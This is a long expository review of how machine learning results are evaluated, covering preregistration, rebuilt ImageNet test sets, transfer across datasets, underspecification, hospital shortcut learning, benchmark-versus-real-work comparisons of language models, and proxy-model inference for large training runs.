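Herrmann and colleagues argue that most experiments in machine learning are exploratory, even if the papers include significance tests. In a confirmatory study, researchers fix the hypothesis and design in advance, whereas in a typical methods paper they have already looked at many results while developing the method. A p-value calculated at the end doesn't account for the variants they discarded, so it understates how easily the new method could have beaten the others by chance. Such a result is a reason to run a confirmatory study, which the paper itself doesn't provide.

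Herrmann and colleagues want more exploratory experiments that aim to explain how methods behave, and they don't consider exploration inferior. Reviewers often reject such experiments because they improve no application. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that strict confirmation is possible yet, since nobody has defined the population of datasets that a comparison should generalise to. They call the best current comparisons "rough" confirmatory research.

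An exploratory result can still be strong evidence. In the calculation above, selecting among 20 analyses is very unlikely to produce a ten-point lead. Whether a result is exploratory matters most when the lead is about one point.

In *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) checked whether researchers distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. They read 115 articles, published in two biostatistics journals in 2023, that tested methods on simulated or real data. None of the articles described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses. In 106 of them (92%), the methods tested included a new one proposed in the same article. Many authors reported that results were "as expected" without having stated any expectations.

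Lange and colleagues call exploratory findings that look like confirmed ones "pseudo-confirmatory". They suspect that such findings are common, but they did not try to classify each article because the articles contained too little information. Most of the articles used only simulated data, and both journals ask for new methods, so the percentages may not apply to machine learning conferences.

A confirmatory study also needs a more specific hypothesis than "our method is better". *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, warns against that hypothesis and advises researchers to specify where, how and why a method works. The team could predict that A's lead over B grows as staining becomes more uneven. New photographs could refute this prediction even if A performed better on average.

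### Four phases of evidence

Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues (2022), in *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*, propose classifying studies of methods in the way that medical researchers classify drug trials:

| Phase | Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proofs and logical arguments | The method could work |
| II | Experiments in a narrow setting | Users can try it with caution |
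| III | Comparisons across many settings, as neutral as possible | Users can apply it safely in a wide range of settings |
| IV | Long experience, including cases where the method breaks down | Users know when to prefer it and when not to |

One of their examples is Firth's correction, which reduces bias in estimates from small samples. The statistician David Firth published the theory in 1993. In 2002, two other researchers used it for datasets in which a predictor perfectly separates two outcomes, where ordinary logistic regression fails. Broader tests followed in 2016 and 2017, and a 2018 review of the problem's causes and remedies came 25 years after Firth's publication.

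In a pilot survey of four biostatistics journals, Heinze and colleagues found mostly phase I studies in one journal, mostly phase II in the other three, and very few phase IV studies in any of them. Regulators keep a drug off the market until it has passed phase III, but anyone can use a new statistical method as soon as its code is public, so the phases are only labels. Heinze and colleagues say the definitions still need work. The team's comparison of A and B on three datasets would be phase II.

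### What the remedies can and cannot do

A neutral comparison is a study of existing methods by people who have no stake in which one wins and, ideally, know all of them equally well. This removes the strongest motive for favourable choices, but the researchers must still make choices that can affect the result. The survival study was meant to be neutral, yet its ranking still depended on the metric and the datasets. Readers also can't fully check whether researchers are neutral, and people without a favourite may lack the skill to use a difficult method well. Blinding helps limit the effect of hidden preferences. One researcher runs the methods and replaces their names with letters, and another analyses the scores without knowing which letter stands for which method.

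**Fixing the design in advance.** Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan before seeing the data. It prevents the inflation in the table above if the plan specifies a single main analysis. Some machine learning researchers now do this. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent fluids, the researchers wrote code that blocked access to the test data unless the registered plan was in place and unchanged. They labelled every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, listed seven groups of predictions and the results that would refute them. It reported the two refutations that occurred.

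A plan is less convincing if nobody else can verify its date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers stored their plan in a private repository without an independent timestamp, and that they wrote it after seeing the results of two related studies. The problem is worse with benchmarks, because the data are already public and an experiment may take only an afternoon, so a team could run it first and register it afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a partial solution, a template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried before settling on the plan.

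Preregistration also can't make a biased design fair. A team that expects method A to do well on small datasets can register a comparison on small datasets. Plans rarely cover everything, either. Much of the survival study's design was fixed beforehand, but some decisions still had to be made during the work. Sauer recommends registering rules for foreseeable problems, such as excluding any method that fails on more than a certain share of datasets. In a registered report, a journal accepts or rejects the study before the results exist, so it can't select studies because they report wins.

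**Reporting all analyses.** If researchers can't justify one metric over another, they can report both. When there are many combinations of choices, Nießl and colleagues draw a map on which each method and each combination is a point, and a method lies closer to the combinations that rank it higher. Readers can then see which choices matter. But the map covers only the alternatives that the researchers thought of, and the 288 rankings are not independent evidence because they all use the same 18 datasets. Counting how often a method wins also gives every combination equal weight, even if some are much more sensible than others. And inventors can't easily report every informal trial they made while developing a method.

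Independent replication, with new data and new researchers, can reveal problems that the original team could not see or did not report. A failed replication is hard to interpret, as the swapped designs showed, because the new team may be less skilled or have a different kind of data in mind. Replication is also unrewarding work, and only nine of the 115 articles that Lange and colleagues read dealt exclusively with existing methods.

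### Does open competition correct the errors?

Some researchers may think that machine learning doesn't need these rules, because data and code are often public, rivals have an incentive to expose weak methods, and users drop methods that don't work. On this view, an inflated claim would do little lasting harm, and registration would mainly slow researchers down.

Some evidence supports this view. Few of the Transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues retested had become popular, so practitioners had apparently ignored many weak ones without waiting for a neutral study. Herrmann and colleagues criticise the field but grant that public leaderboards give critics concrete reference points. Dehghani and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of competitions on the website Kaggle that found no significant overfitting to the test sets in classification contests.

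But correction can be slow. Wen and colleagues did not show until 2025 how much the claims for new optimizers depended on a weak AdamW baseline. Rival researchers had little reason to find the error sooner, since the weak baseline made their own methods look better too. Sauer adds that early reputations tend to persist because researchers include well-regarded methods in their comparisons, which makes those methods better known whether or not they deserve it.

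Later use is also an imperfect test. A paper that uses A as a baseline usually promotes a newer method, and its authors may tune A as carelessly as the team tuned B. If A performs worse, readers can't tell whether the original claim was inflated or the new comparison was unfair.

The competitions with the most credible results have strict rules. AlgoPerf's organisers, for example, fixed its rules in advance, which serves much the same purpose as preregistering a neutral comparison.

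## Do results carry over to new datasets and to real use?

Fixing the rules in advance makes a comparison fairer, but the result may still not hold on other data. Checking this requires collecting new data and running the methods again, which researchers have done most thoroughly for image classifiers. On new photographs, the models' accuracy usually drops, but their ranking stays much the same.

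### Rebuilding a famous test set

ImageNet was for years the main benchmark in image classification. Researchers chose their models by accuracy on the same held-out photographs, so the models were no longer independent of the test data. Part of the apparent progress could have come from choosing models that happened to suit those photographs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set in the same way as the old one:

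1. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, the website that ImageNet's creators had used, and kept only uploads from a similar period.
2. They paid online workers to look at grids of 48 photographs and select those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the grids also contained some of the original test photographs.
3. They calculated each photograph's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who selected it. For each class they drew ten new photographs with selection frequencies similar to those of the originals, and they removed mistakes by hand.

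This gave them 10,000 new test photographs. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, then ran dozens of published models on both sets. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy, old test set | Accuracy, new test set | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4, 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21, 21 |
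| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64, 64 |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31, 31 |

Recht and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, which they equate with five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

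### Why reuse was not the main cause

Let L be a model's error rate, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions that they come from. The difference between the two error rates then has three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the effect of fitting models to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is chance in drawing the new test set. Chance is too small to explain the drop, because the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy measured on 10,000 photographs extends at most one percentage point on either side.

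To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same photographs, so if reuse were the main cause, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth about 1.7.

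A slope above 1 might suggest that newer models cope better with unfamiliar photographs, but there is a simpler explanation. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which each photograph has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

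accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Harder photographs raise μ, which lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. The ranking therefore stays the same, but a classifier with accuracy near 100% loses fewer percentage points than one near 70%.

The CIFAR-10 figures fit this account closely. The drop from 85.6% to 73.1% for random features corresponds to a step of 0.45 inside Φ. The same step would take the best network from 98.4% to 95.5%, exactly what Recht and colleagues measured. On ImageNet, AlexNet's drop predicts a new accuracy of 73.7% for PNASNet, 1.5 points above the measured value. Some overfitting by newer models or a wider spread of difficulty in the new photographs could explain this difference, but overfitting could not explain most of PNASNet's 10.7-point drop.

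Recht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing old and new models would not reveal the effect of test set reuse if it had inflated every model's accuracy by the same amount. Newer models would then not have lost more accuracy than older ones.

Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same candidates, and these give better evidence that the photographs themselves caused the drop. Workers had selected the original photographs 71% of the time on average.

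| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them. This gap is about as large as the range in accuracy among all the tested neural networks that were more accurate than AlexNet.

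Workers selected the matched set's photographs slightly more often than the originals, yet the set was much harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per photograph, some unclear photographs get a high frequency by chance. The unfiltered Flickr results contained many unclear photographs, so a new photograph with a frequency of 0.7 was probably less clear than an original with the same frequency. If so, a small statistical effect can make even a careful copy of a distribution inaccurate, and a model's accuracy then depends on details of data collection that few papers report.

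### Training again on other datasets

Most of the models in this test were already trained, and they met new examples of familiar classes. A claim about a learning algorithm on other datasets requires new training. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took 16 network designs and measured their accuracy on 12 other image datasets, which included food, aircraft, textures and flowers. They used each design in three ways:

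- **Fixed features.** They trained the network on ImageNet, kept its weights, and trained only a simple linear classifier on the output of its second-to-last layer.
- **Fine-tuning.** They started from the ImageNet weights and continued training the whole network on the new dataset.
- **Training from scratch.** They started from random weights, so only the design carried over from ImageNet.

The table shows how closely accuracy on ImageNet matched average accuracy on the 12 datasets. The last column gives an estimate of how often the better of two designs on ImageNet was also better on the new data. The estimate is a rough conversion from the rank correlation and assumes the accuracies follow a bell curve.

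| Use on the new datasets | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, same training settings for all | 0.99 | about 96% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | about 93% |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 | about 71% |
| Fixed features, publicly released models | 0.37 | about 67% |

The difference between the two rows for fixed features came from the training settings. Many public models used techniques such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from giving very confident answers. For one family of networks, four such settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst network designs. Someone who picked a public model by its ImageNet score would therefore often have picked the wrong one for another dataset.

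The correlation was much weaker for models trained from scratch, which is the closest test of whether a method is better on other datasets. It was 0.29 (not statistically significant) on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples, and 0.86 on the larger ones. Averaging over the 12 datasets also hides variation between them.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a more demanding test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it, and trained six well-known methods on it from scratch. Each method had improved on earlier results on ImageNet. The six methods ranked in the same order on both datasets, which had a 1 in 720 chance of happening if the new order were random. The size of each method's improvement over its predecessors was also strongly correlated between the datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt point out, however,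 that absolute accuracy usually drops sharply even under small changes to a dataset.

The results from *ImageNot* and from training on small datasets are compatible. *ImageNot* matches the size of ImageNet and compares six milestone methods from several years of research. The 16 designs that Kornblith and colleagues compared were closer in accuracy, ranging from 71.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet, and most of the new datasets were small. Stable rankings among milestones are good evidence that years of work on ImageNet led to better methods in general, but much weaker evidence that a small gain reported in a single paper is a general improvement.

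PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet test set, but the two nearly tied on the rebuilt one, with NASNet ahead by less than 0.1 points. The overall ranking of models still looked stable because most pairs were many points apart. The team in the running example leads by only 0.8 points, so it can't rely on that overall stability.

Relabelling the same photographs can also change how much a small gain in accuracy matters. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reassessed recent models with more careful labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, accuracy on the new labels rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. The relationship was weaker among the more accurate half, and several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. For models this accurate, a higher score on the old labels may partly reflect mistakes in those labels.

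### Where the ranking changes

Rankings change more when the task is different. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) used image classifiers as a starting point for predicting where people look in a photograph. The researchers trained 20 copies of the system with each classifier. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the predictions got much better as the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet rose. They then improved more slowly, were best with DenseNet-201, and got worse with classifiers that had still higher ImageNet accuracy.

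*LOVM* (2023) reports a similar problem for models that connect images with text. Ranking these models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every purpose, so it missed changes in their true ranking from one dataset to another, including on tasks other than classifying ordinary photographs.

The ranking of language models can change from one field to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra trailed by 164 to 167.

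The model with a single skill s cannot produce such reversals. They require at least two abilities that matter to different degrees on different datasets. Suppose that A leads B by 6 points on unevenly stained photographs and trails by 0.5 points on the rest. If 20% of the photographs in the team's datasets have uneven staining, A's overall lead is

0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points

In a hospital where only 5% of photographs have uneven staining, the same calculation gives −0.2 points, so B does better there, as it does whenever the share is below about 8%. Both results are correct, and the methods are the same in both places.

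### What each step from a score to a claim requires

Freiesleben and Zezulka organise this evidence by the inference a researcher wants to draw. Their conditions for generalisation and for decisions came up in the first section, and the table adds the conditions for the steps in between. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would support each step.

| Inference | What the researcher concludes | Conditions | Evidence |
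|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score or rank holds for new data from the same source | Test data are independent of the models, an i.i.d. sample, and numerous enough | Records of how people collected and used the test data, error bars, a rebuilt test set |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Results are stable on related problems and data, and informative about other metrics | Results on several datasets and metrics |
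| Conceptualisation | It holds for the task that people describe in words | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success | Expert judgement, checks of labels and classes |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule reflects what outcomes are worth, is fair to subgroups, and does no wider harm | Costs of errors, results for each subgroup, effects after adoption |

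Results on other data can't show whether the conceptualisation step is right, because several benchmarks can share the same mistaken idea of the task. ImageNet gives every photograph a single label, although about a fifth of them have several plausible ones. To allow for this, its competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model gets full marks for guessing this along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, another terrier, and two objects visible in the street.

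They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at image classification, but not about how accurate those models will be elsewhere. This seems right for large differences between models. However, they cite the study of 16 network designs as showing that rank is almost perfectly preserved, which is true only of the networks pretrained on ImageNet. The result for networks trained from scratch supports a weaker conclusion.

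The extrapolation conditions are also limited, because someone who already knew that results were stable on all relevant datasets would not need to extrapolate. In practice, researchers test only a few datasets and have to assume that the others are similar. To justify that assumption, they still need one of the warrants described earlier, such as random sampling or an argument from shared features. The framework is most useful for finding the weakest step, which for the team is extrapolation.

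### When every model does badly

Researchers sometimes want to draw a conclusion from low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American teenagers and their families, including school grades at age 15, material hardship in the household, and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had data from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children were born.

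The organisers scored each prediction by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from giving every teenager the average grade, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90.

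It is tempting to conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka go through the steps that this would take:

- **Generalisation** is well supported, because the test answers came from a survey wave that nobody outside had seen. Which model won is much less certain. When researchers resampled the test data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. That matters little here, because the conclusion is about all the models.
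- **Extrapolation** has mixed support. Other studies also found low accuracy for outcomes such as long-term unemployment. But one study predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with an R² of 0.53, and another predicted which students would drop out with high accuracy.
- **Conceptualisation** is plausible only within limits. The survey deliberately included many unmarried parents in large cities, who were poorer than the average American family, and adolescence is an unusually changeable time of life.

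The claim also needs what they call a **predictability inference**, a step from "these models did badly" to "no model could do well". This inference requires that the models are varied and have enough data to approach the best possible predictor, and that the survey measured the features that matter. The 160 entries covered most of the methods available at the time, but with 12,942 features for 4,242 families, the models may have had too little data to find the useful patterns.

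To test the condition about features, researchers interviewed 40 of the teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly, along with their families. They found that the survey had recorded some things too coarsely or wrongly and had missed others. One child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside the immediate family, which no survey question covered. Some grades were affected by events after the survey, which no earlier question could have captured.

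Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from typically available data will probably remain poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people. A claim that nothing can predict an outcome is harder to support than a claim that one method works, because a single better model or new survey question can refute it. The same applies to claims in machine learning papers that every method fails on a new benchmark.

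### Equally accurate models that fail differently

A hospital laboratory uses a single trained model, not a ranking of methods, and models with the same test accuracy can behave very differently there. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A learning algorithm is underspecified if its training data and test score don't determine which of many equally accurate models it returns, and those models differ in ways that matter in use.

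Suppose that in the training photographs one type of blood cell usually has an irregular nucleus and a darker stain, because one laboratory prepared most of those samples. A network can reach 90% accuracy by relying on the shape, the stain, or a mixture, and the random seed may determine which. At a laboratory that stains all its samples lightly, a network that relies on shape might still be right 88% of the time, while one that relies on the stain might be right only 70% of the time. A test set from the same source as the training photographs can't distinguish the two networks, even if it contains a million photographs.

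D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their seeds and had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The networks' accuracy varied much more on data that differed from the training set, such as distorted photographs and, in a medical task, images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The true accuracies of Jordan's ImageNet networks, described earlier, also differed far more on sketches than on ordinary photographs.

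Underspecification makes changed data a bigger problem because harder photographs lower some models' accuracy more than others'. If every model lost the same amount, the original test would still identify the best one. Because the drops differ, choosing the seed with the highest test accuracy does not protect against a large drop. The team should report how each of A's five models does on photographs from other laboratories, because an average could hide one that fails badly.

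Medical data from several hospitals make it especially easy for a model to learn the wrong thing. Imagine a network that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. It trains on equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, where 40% and 2% of patients have the disease. Suppose that it learns only to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the image, and gives every X-ray from the first hospital a higher risk. A standard measure of such a network is how often it gives a sick patient a higher risk than a healthy one, with ties counting as half. For every 100 X-rays from each hospital there are 42 sick and 158 healthy patients, and the result is

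(40 × 98 + ½ × (40 × 60 + 2 × 98)) / (42 × 158) = 0.79

| Test data | Score of a network that recognises only the hospital |
|---|---|
| Both training hospitals together | 0.79 |
| First hospital alone | 0.50 |
| Second hospital alone | 0.50 |
| A third hospital | 0.50 |

Guessing would score 0.50. Even though the pooled test set covers two hospitals, a network can score well on it without having learned anything about pneumonia. Reporting results for each hospital separately would expose this problem before anyone used the network.

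Real networks learn both medical signs and shortcuts of this kind. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, studied X-rays from three American institutions with very different rates of pneumonia. A network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. A pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from two of the institutions did clearly better on new patients from those two than on patients from the third.

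Even a model that keeps its accuracy in a new hospital may be the wrong choice, because the hospital also has to consider how harmful each kind of mistake is. On a test set of 2,000 cells, A makes 184 errors and B makes 200. Suppose 60 of A's errors and 40 of B's are missed cancer cells, the rest are false alarms, and the hospital considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. With misses weighted this way, A's errors total 60 × 10 + 124 = 724 and B's total 40 × 10 + 160 = 560, so B is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

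### Level on benchmarks, apart at work

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the benchmark index run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's daily work, and graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. No model met the full standard on any task.

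In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied for the lead at 65% in the first round of this test. Those two also had similar index scores. Models with similar index scores therefore did similar work in October but quite different work a month later.

A gap of 17 points may be less certain than it looks. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a second round had the same number, and the lead varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 17 points either side of the average and barely exclude zero. The tasks also came from a single organisation, so even a precise result would mainly apply to work like Epoch's.

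A different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It did badly in software engineering, however. The two results are compatible because they average over different kinds of work.

The average score is also a poor guide to how much work a company could hand over to a model. Hong and colleagues grade each task on a list of requirements, and a human would have to correct any output that missed one. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each independently with a probability of 82%, it would meet all ten 14% of the time. If the probability were 65%, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because requirements are not independent and some are much harder than others. Epoch removed a chart-making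 task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the finding that models failed every task partly reflects which tasks remained.

Benchmarks that imitate paid work have a similar limit. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores improve. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so high scores would not show that a model could do a whole job. An employer choosing between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would learn more by trying both on a random sample of its own tasks and counting the results it could use without corrections than by comparing their places on an index.

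## What can be inferred about large models that are trained only once?

The team in the running example could train each method five times. Developers of the largest language models can rarely repeat a training run, because each one occupies tens of thousands of processors. A single run gives no estimate of how much results vary between runs, however many questions the developers use to test the model.

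Scores may vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion weights three times on each of 25 datasets. On most tests, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets. With that much variation, two runs of the same procedure would differ by more than 5.5 points about 5% of the time. Finding out whether much larger models vary as much would require repeating their training runs.

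### A change to training as a treatment

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses. Its training recipe, ψ, is everything the developer controls, including the network design, the training data and the seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, such as adding mathematics text. The outcome, y, is what the developer wants to improve, such as a score on reasoning problems. The effect of the treatment is

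τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(a) is the outcome with the change and y(∅) the outcome without it. The ideal experiment would train many models with the mathematics text and many without, then compare the averages. A developer with one run sees only one of the two outcomes and has to infer the other. Because ψ includes the seeds, the effect in this definition belongs to one set of seeds. Someone who wants to know whether mathematics text helps in general also has to average over seeds.

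König and colleagues judge studies by four types of validity taken from the social sciences. An estimate has statistical validity if it is close to the value the same study would give with unlimited data. It has internal validity if the mathematics text caused the difference, rather than something else that changed at the same time. External validity requires the effect to hold for the recipe the developer cares about. Construct validity requires the study's treatment and outcome to match those in the research question.

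Researchers who can't run the ideal experiment usually train smaller models, compare models that other people have released, or treat parts of one training run as separate experiments. Each approach saves computing time by relying on an extra assumption.

### Small models in place of large ones

A proxy model is a smaller model that the developer trains with a scaled-down version of the same recipe. The developer can afford many small runs and decides which of them get the mathematics text, so statistical and internal validity are within reach. The difficulty is external validity. If ψ′ is the small recipe, the developer has to assume that

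τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Many decisions about large models don't require an effect to be equally large in small models. For example, a developer choosing between two datasets only needs the one that is better for small models to be better for large ones too. A scaling law, which is a formula that researchers fit to results from models of several sizes, can also describe an effect that changes with size, as long as it changes predictably.

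Small runs alone can't show that even the weaker assumption holds. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, and below it every model performs at chance, so the mathematics text makes no visible difference. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at leading companies often train the same small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings, and that even minor changes to those settings can reverse the conclusion about which dataset is better. As in comparisons of optimizers, a shared setting may suit one candidate better than another.

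Researchers can also keep the large model and use a cheaper treatment. To study whether a model reveals private text from its training data, they often fine-tune a finished model on that text for several passes, because repeating the original training would cost too much. This assumes that fine-tuning has the same effect as the original training. König and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because models memorise text they see repeatedly but typically forget text they saw once, early in training. These experiments therefore tend to overestimate leaks, and developers who rely on them may give up performance for protection they don't need. Using an outcome that is cheaper to measure can mislead in a similar way. Some researchers estimate a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions, but König and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates fail for the best models.

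### How often small runs pick the better data

*DataDecide* gives the most detailed evidence on choosing data with small models. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 datasets, and scored them on ten multiple-choice tests. They defined the better of two datasets as the one with the higher average score at 1 billion weights over three seeds. Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million weights picked the better one in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computation needed for one with 1 billion weights.

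The ranking was therefore wrong for about 60 pairs. Some of these may be errors in the reference ranking. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the true order of similar datasets is uncertain even at full size. Confusing two nearly equal datasets also does little harm.

Scaling laws should have an advantage, because a ranking at one size can't predict that a dataset will fall behind at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues predicted a model's loss L from its training compute C, and then its accuracy from its loss:

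L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants that they fitted separately for each dataset. The ranking of two datasets can therefore reverse as compute grows. Suppose C is measured in multiples of a small run's compute, and the loss is 2.0 + 1.0/C^0.3 for dataset P and 2.1 + 0.8/C^0.3 for dataset Q. Q is better in the small run, with a loss of 2.9 against 3.0. The curves cross at about ten times the compute, and at 100 times the compute P is better, with 2.25 against 2.30.

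Even so, none of the eight scaling-law methods tested made better decisions than a simple ranking for the same compute. This may be because fitting a scaling law requires estimating several constants from a few noisy runs, and the resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of predicting where scaling curves cross.

The choice of test and metric mattered more. On an easy science test, small models could predict which dataset was better using a tiny fraction of the full compute. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the models were full size. On two programming tests, the small models solved so few problems that their accuracy couldn't separate the datasets. Magnusson and colleagues then ranked the datasets by the probability that the models gave to correct solutions, which identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. The same metric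 did not help on two mathematics tests.

These results cover about a 50-fold increase in compute, and the largest models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Other studies disagree about how well larger extrapolations work. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large models in similar ways. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that test scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a formula with two constants accurately described test scores for models with up to 17 billion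 weights.

Both findings could be right if trends are regular within one recipe but differ between recipes. The 17-billion-weight study held the ratio of training text to model size fixed. König and colleagues describe a similar pattern. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but several others found that a scaling law held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. A developer who wants to know the effect of new data is changing that mix, so accurate forecasts for a fixed recipe are weak evidence that a forecast of this effect will be accurate.

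Test scores are also harder to predict than loss. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2025) explains that a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 will choose it if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes with model size.

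### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers can collect the published details of existing models, without training any themselves, and look for recipe choices that are associated with high scores. This provides evidence about full-size models, but the recipes weren't assigned at random. To interpret a difference in scores as the effect of a feature, researchers have to assume exchangeability. This means that the models with the feature and the models without it would have had the same average score as each other if all of them had the feature, and also if none of them did.

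Differences in release date can make it hard to tell why one model outperforms another. Newer models need much less compute to reach a given score. This could be due to better network designs, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the tests. Suppose that such data adds 10 points to a score and a new design adds nothing. If 80% of models with the new design and 20% of the others used such data, the new design would appear to add 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). Comparing only models with similar data would remove this error, but developers often keep their data secret.

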